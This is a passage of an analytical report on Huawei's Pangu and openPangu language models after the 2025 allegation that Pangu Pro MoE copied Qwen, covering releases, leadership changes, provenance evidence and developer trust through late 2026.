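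Reuse itself can be explained without any of these pressures. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many Chinese laboratories initially built their models on Meta's open-weight Llama and its architecture. Zhang Xinyue recalled the criticism of 01.AI, a Chinese start-up, for borrowing Llama's architecture in its Yi-34B model. One Hacker News commenter dismissed the Pangu affair as a "Who cares?" level of offence, and others argued that developers who train on copyrighted text without permission cannot fairly complain about copying.

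Another commenter replied that the issue was a company "falsely claiming to have expertise it does not have". This is a better answer to the argument that this is normal practice than an appeal to intellectual property. Someone in the same discussion contrasted Huawei with Apple, which had recently built a coding model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and added ideas of its own. If Huawei did start from Qwen, it could have presented Pangu Pro MoE the same way, but it would have had to give up the claim that the model was entirely the product of Ascend.

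## Pangu and trust in its releases, autumn 2025 to late 2026

Less than three months after the dispute, Huawei changed who ran Pangu. On 29 September 2025, it appointed Richard Yu, the head of its consumer business, as director of its Investment Review Board, which makes the final decisions on product investment. *Huawei Entrusts Richard Yu With Another Executive Role to Oversee AI Strategy* (Li, 2025) cites an internal document about the appointment signed by Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder. Yu later said the company had also put him in charge of Pangu shortly before the National Day holiday, which begins on 1 October.

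An unnamed insider told Yicai that the appointment meant Huawei's AI strategy would now be driven by commercial results rather than technology, and that research without short-term prospects would face stricter scrutiny. Huawei had commercial reasons for this shift, since its cloud division had not yet made a profit. In August the press had reported plans to merge or cut dozens of the division's departments and concentrate on AI. DIGITIMES wrote that Huawei also reorganised the original Pangu team in 2025, and that the market widely took this as a sign that senior executives were dissatisfied. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect that the plagiarism allegation played a part, but none of these accounts quotes anyone at Huawei saying so.

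### New weights and Wang Yunhe's departure

On 15 October Huawei released openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 39 billion of its 718 billion parameters for each token. Huawei trained it on Ascend processors, according to *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025), a notice from Huawei's Ascend developer community (昇腾社区).

The employee's letter had alleged that one of Huawei's two efforts to build a model of this size started from DeepSeek-V3's weights. Because both companies had released their weights, outsiders could now check this claim, as Ruichong Zhang had done with Pangu Pro MoE. Running the Huawei model in the setup the notice describes takes at least 32 Ascend processors, but comparing its weights with DeepSeek's takes much less hardware because a researcher can load one matrix at a time. No such comparison appears to have been published.

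Huawei also released *openPangu-R-72B-2512*, a successor of about the same size as the disputed model, Pangu Pro MoE. Its name suggests a date of December 2025, and its model card gives 74 billion parameters and 24 trillion training tokens. The model has 50 layers and represents each token with 4,608 numbers, whereas Pangu Pro MoE has 48 layers and uses 5,120. Huawei therefore cannot simply have continued training the older model unchanged, but the different dimensions do not prove that it trained the new one from scratch, since a developer can add layers to a trained model or remove channels from it. The card lists Huawei's own benchmark scores and none for other developers' models.

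On 20 March 2026 Huawei announced that it would open-source Pangu, though it had already published several Pangu models. Wang Yunhe attended the event as project leader and confirmed his resignation eight days later. Li reported in June that Wang's start-up, Jiyuan Lvdong Technology, works on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Wang registered the company on 8 April, and its first funding round valued it at $100 million. Its chief technology officer is Han Kai, a former chief researcher at Noah's Ark Lab who co-wrote the technical report on Pangu Pro MoE.

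DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* said that Wang's departure had renewed attention to the events of July 2025, but made no other connection between them. It included no explanation from Wang for leaving. Wang had stayed for eight months after the allegations, so the departure is weak evidence of whether they were true.

### openPangu 2.0

At Huawei's developer conference on 12 June 2026, Yu called the company a pioneer that had released Pangu before the world knew what large models were. He admitted that "for all sorts of reasons" it had not done Pangu well, and said this should not have happened. He promised to make Pangu first in China and eventually first in the world. According to 华尔街见闻's *余承东开始反思盘古大模型了* (2026), which reported the speech, Yu had unveiled the Pangu series himself in 2021, when he was also chief executive of Huawei Cloud. In the quoted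 remarks, he admitted poor results but did not address the copying allegation.

Yu used the conference to present openPangu 2.0, which has two versions:

- **Flash** has 92 billion parameters, of which about 6 billion process each token. Its release on 30 June appears in 第一财经's *华为：openPangu-2.0-Flash模型正式开源上线* (2026).
- **Pro** has 505 billion parameters, of which about 18 billion process each token. Huawei released its weights, basic inference code and a technical report on 31 July, according to 凤凰网科技's *余承东说到做到* (2026).

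The most detailed press account of Pro is 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026), although it understates Flash's size by a factor of ten and dates Flash's release to the conference. Huawei trained Pro on about 34 trillion tokens in three stages. The first used roughly 25 trillion tokens for general knowledge, and the second used 8 trillion, mainly for reasoning and programming. The last 1.4 trillion included long documents and records of agents at work. Huawei then fine-tuned the model, used reinforcement learning to train several specialist versions in areas such as logic and coding, and combined their abilities in one model.

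智东西 observed that the technical report gave results only for Huawei's two models. Huawei still called them competitive on the main benchmarks, though it conceded a clear gap with the best models on complex, real-world software engineering. The concession is to Huawei's credit, but without other companies' scores on the same tests, readers cannot tell how large the gap is or check the claim that the models are competitive.

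Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) reported Huawei's statement that it had done all of Pro's pretraining on Ascend 910B processors, without Nvidia chips. The article said that, if this was confirmed, Pro would be the first open-weight model above 500 billion parameters trained that way. That "first" is doubtful, because nine months earlier Huawei had said that its 718-billion-parameter model was trained on Ascend. The article also noted that earlier Ascend chips reportedly contained parts made by Taiwan's TSMC and by Samsung, so training on Ascend does not mean the supply chain is wholly Chinese.

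### What the training code can and cannot show

In late September Huawei added the code for pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) reported. This was more than Huawei had disclosed about Pangu Pro MoE. Outsiders can read how the training works and look for borrowed code, and those with Ascend hardware can try the procedure on a small model.

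The code cannot show where the published weights came from, because a training program can usually start from either random numbers or a saved model, depending on a setting the operator chooses at launch.

Three further kinds of record would narrow this down:

1. **The training data.** With the data, its order and the settings, another laboratory could in principle repeat the run. 智东西 listed the types of material that Huawei used, such as web pages, books and code, but a list of types is not enough to repeat anything. Few organisations could afford to process 34 trillion tokens in any case.
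2. **The logs.** These record the model's prediction error, or loss, at each step. A model with random weights initially gives every token about the same probability, so its loss starts near the natural logarithm of the number of tokens in its vocabulary. For the 153,000 tokens of openPangu-R-72B-2512, that is about 11.9. A trained model that kept its vocabulary would start far lower. One with a new vocabulary might start high too, but would probably improve unusually fast.
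3. **Intermediate checkpoints.** These are copies of the weights saved during training. If a model began as a copy, its earliest checkpoints should resemble the original more closely than the final weights do. Checkpoints are also harder to invent than logs, because outsiders can run them and measure the loss themselves.

None of the reports on the 2.0 releases mentions logs or intermediate checkpoints. Even a complete set for openPangu 2.0 would not show whether Huawei used Qwen's weights for Pangu Pro MoE in 2025, because Huawei could have trained its 2026 models from scratch either way.

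### The November replacement

On 1 November Huawei Cloud announced that it would withdraw both 2.0 models from its hosted service, where customers pay to use models on Huawei's computers. It would stop selling access to the two models on 6 November and end access on 30 November. IT之家's *华为云openPangu两款模型11月6日停售* (2026) reported that Huawei advised customers to replace Flash with a DeepSeek model and Pro with GLM-5.3, from Zhipu. It said new Pangu versions were on the way, but gave no names or dates.

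Some reports took this to mean that Huawei Cloud had stopped selling Pangu altogether. On 5 November 第一财经's *华为云即将于本月中旬更新上线盘古模型开源版本* (2026), citing the newspaper 证券时报, called that a misreading and said that openPangu-2.1-Pro would follow on 15 November. It launched that day, as 每日经济新闻's *开源盘古模型openPangu-2.1-Pro正式上线华为云* (2026) confirmed. The upgrade focused on agents, faster inference and programming, including writing apps for HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system, and generating low-level code for Ascend. The older models went offline as planned on 30 November, according to IT之家's *2.1-Pro 接棒* (2026).

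A hosted service is much less useful than published weights for checking a model's origin, because customers can study the model's answers but not its weight matrices. The November reports describe 2.1-Pro as open-source, but they announce its arrival on Huawei Cloud without saying which files Huawei had published. Withdrawing the hosted 2.0 models did not remove weights that people had already downloaded.

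Pointing customers to DeepSeek and Zhipu is weak evidence of lost confidence in Pangu, since Huawei Cloud also sells access to other developers' models and had its own replacement ready two weeks later. The move still looks awkward for a company whose executive had promised to be first in the world.

### Whether the dispute damaged trust

The clearest statement that the plagiarism claims damaged trust in Pangu comes from DIGITIMES, which wrote in June 2026 that they had hurt Pangu's brand and raised doubts about Huawei's ability to innovate in foundation models. Unnamed market analysts told the outlet that Huawei had to rebuild developers' trust. The article cited no surveys, lost contracts or usage figures to support this.

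DIGITIMES called the controversy "the real turning point" for Pangu, but its argument relies partly on misdating the controversy to 2024. Its own March article had given the correct year, 2025. DIGITIMES also reported that Pangu began losing visibility after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the allegation may have worsened Pangu's problems but could not have started them.

Download counts confirm that Pangu has a small following on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models. 智东西 reported 39,935 downloads in a month for a version of Flash in GGUF, a file format for running models on local computers. In August 2026 Hugging Face showed 5.31 million downloads for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, about 130 times as many as for that version of Flash, and 1.41 million for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An unofficial copy of Pangu Pro MoE on the site had 25 downloads in a month that spring.

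These figures are a poor measure of trust. They leave out GitCode, where Huawei publishes its models, and they compare a converted copy of one model with the original release of another. They also cannot show whether downloads fell after the allegation, because HonestAGI made it within days of Pangu Pro MoE's release and there is no meaningful record of earlier downloads.

Some developers have chosen to build on openPangu. *OSUM-Pangu* (2026) describes an open speech-understanding model based on it and made on Ascend. In *openPangu-2.0-Flash-GGUF*, the developer mrexodia converted Flash to run on Nvidia and Apple hardware. This required adapting llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, because the standard version could not load Flash's architecture, and writing special code for Nvidia chips. The converted model produced about 25 tokens a second on a small Nvidia computer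 and could find a planted fact in texts of up to 100,000 tokens, which is evidence that the published weights work on chips other than Huawei's. A developer with no view on the events of 2025 may still pass over openPangu because it is hard to run, or because it comes under Huawei's own licence instead of a familiar one like Apache 2.0.

Independent evaluation is scarcer. Open Source For You noted in August 2026 that no independent benchmark organisation had verified Huawei's performance claims for Pro. *An Empirical Study of openPangu Quantization on Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports test results for the much smaller openPangu-7B, but it was designed to measure how compression affects the model. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.2 to 65.2. These results are useful for deciding how to run the model but of little use for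 comparing openPangu with Qwen.

No provenance test of the 2.0 models appears to be public. Chen and colleagues published their comparison after Huawei had released both sets of weights, but did not cover them. A finding that the new models shared no ancestry with competitors' models would probably improve their reputation more than another set of Huawei's own scores.

### Other explanations for Pangu's weak standing

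Huawei has publicly given only a partial explanation. Yu attributed Pangu's past performance to "all sorts of reasons" but named none. Yu did discuss computing power, but in answer to a different question, which was why Huawei had not built a model with trillions of parameters as some American companies had. Yu said that most Ascend processors went to other Chinese companies, leaving Huawei very few, and that training such a model would also cost a great deal.

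Extending this to Pangu's earlier troubles is reasonable, but it is an inference. Huawei's training runs grew much larger over time despite scarcity. Training compute grows roughly with active parameters multiplied by tokens, and on Huawei's figures that product was nearly three times as large for openPangu-2.0-Pro as for Pangu Pro MoE. A company can still fall behind if its competitors' computing budgets grow faster than its own.

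The early focus on industrial customers fits the timing better. 华尔街见闻 argued that Huawei had designed Pangu for industries, not consumers, which made sense in 2021 but left the model without a public following once competition shifted to general abilities and developer communities. Huawei has never presented this focus as a mistake. In September 2025 Huawei Cloud was still promoting Pangu's work on industry-specific problems, and described openPangu as a way to show developers how to use its computing power efficiently. If that is openPangu's main purpose, a small share of downloads matters less to Huawei than it would to a company that depends on its models for income.

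The loss of engineers also began before the dispute. Li counted at least ten specialists in AI, autonomous driving and chips who had left Huawei over two to three years to found companies, one of them as early as 2023. DIGITIMES said Wang's exit raised questions about the pace of Pangu's development. That is plausible, though Flash and Pro both came out within about four months of his exit. Investors do not seem to have held the controversy against the people involved. Industry insiders told Li that backers were paying a premium for Huawei's engineering experience, and that premium extended to the former head of the laboratory that developed Pangu Pro MoE.
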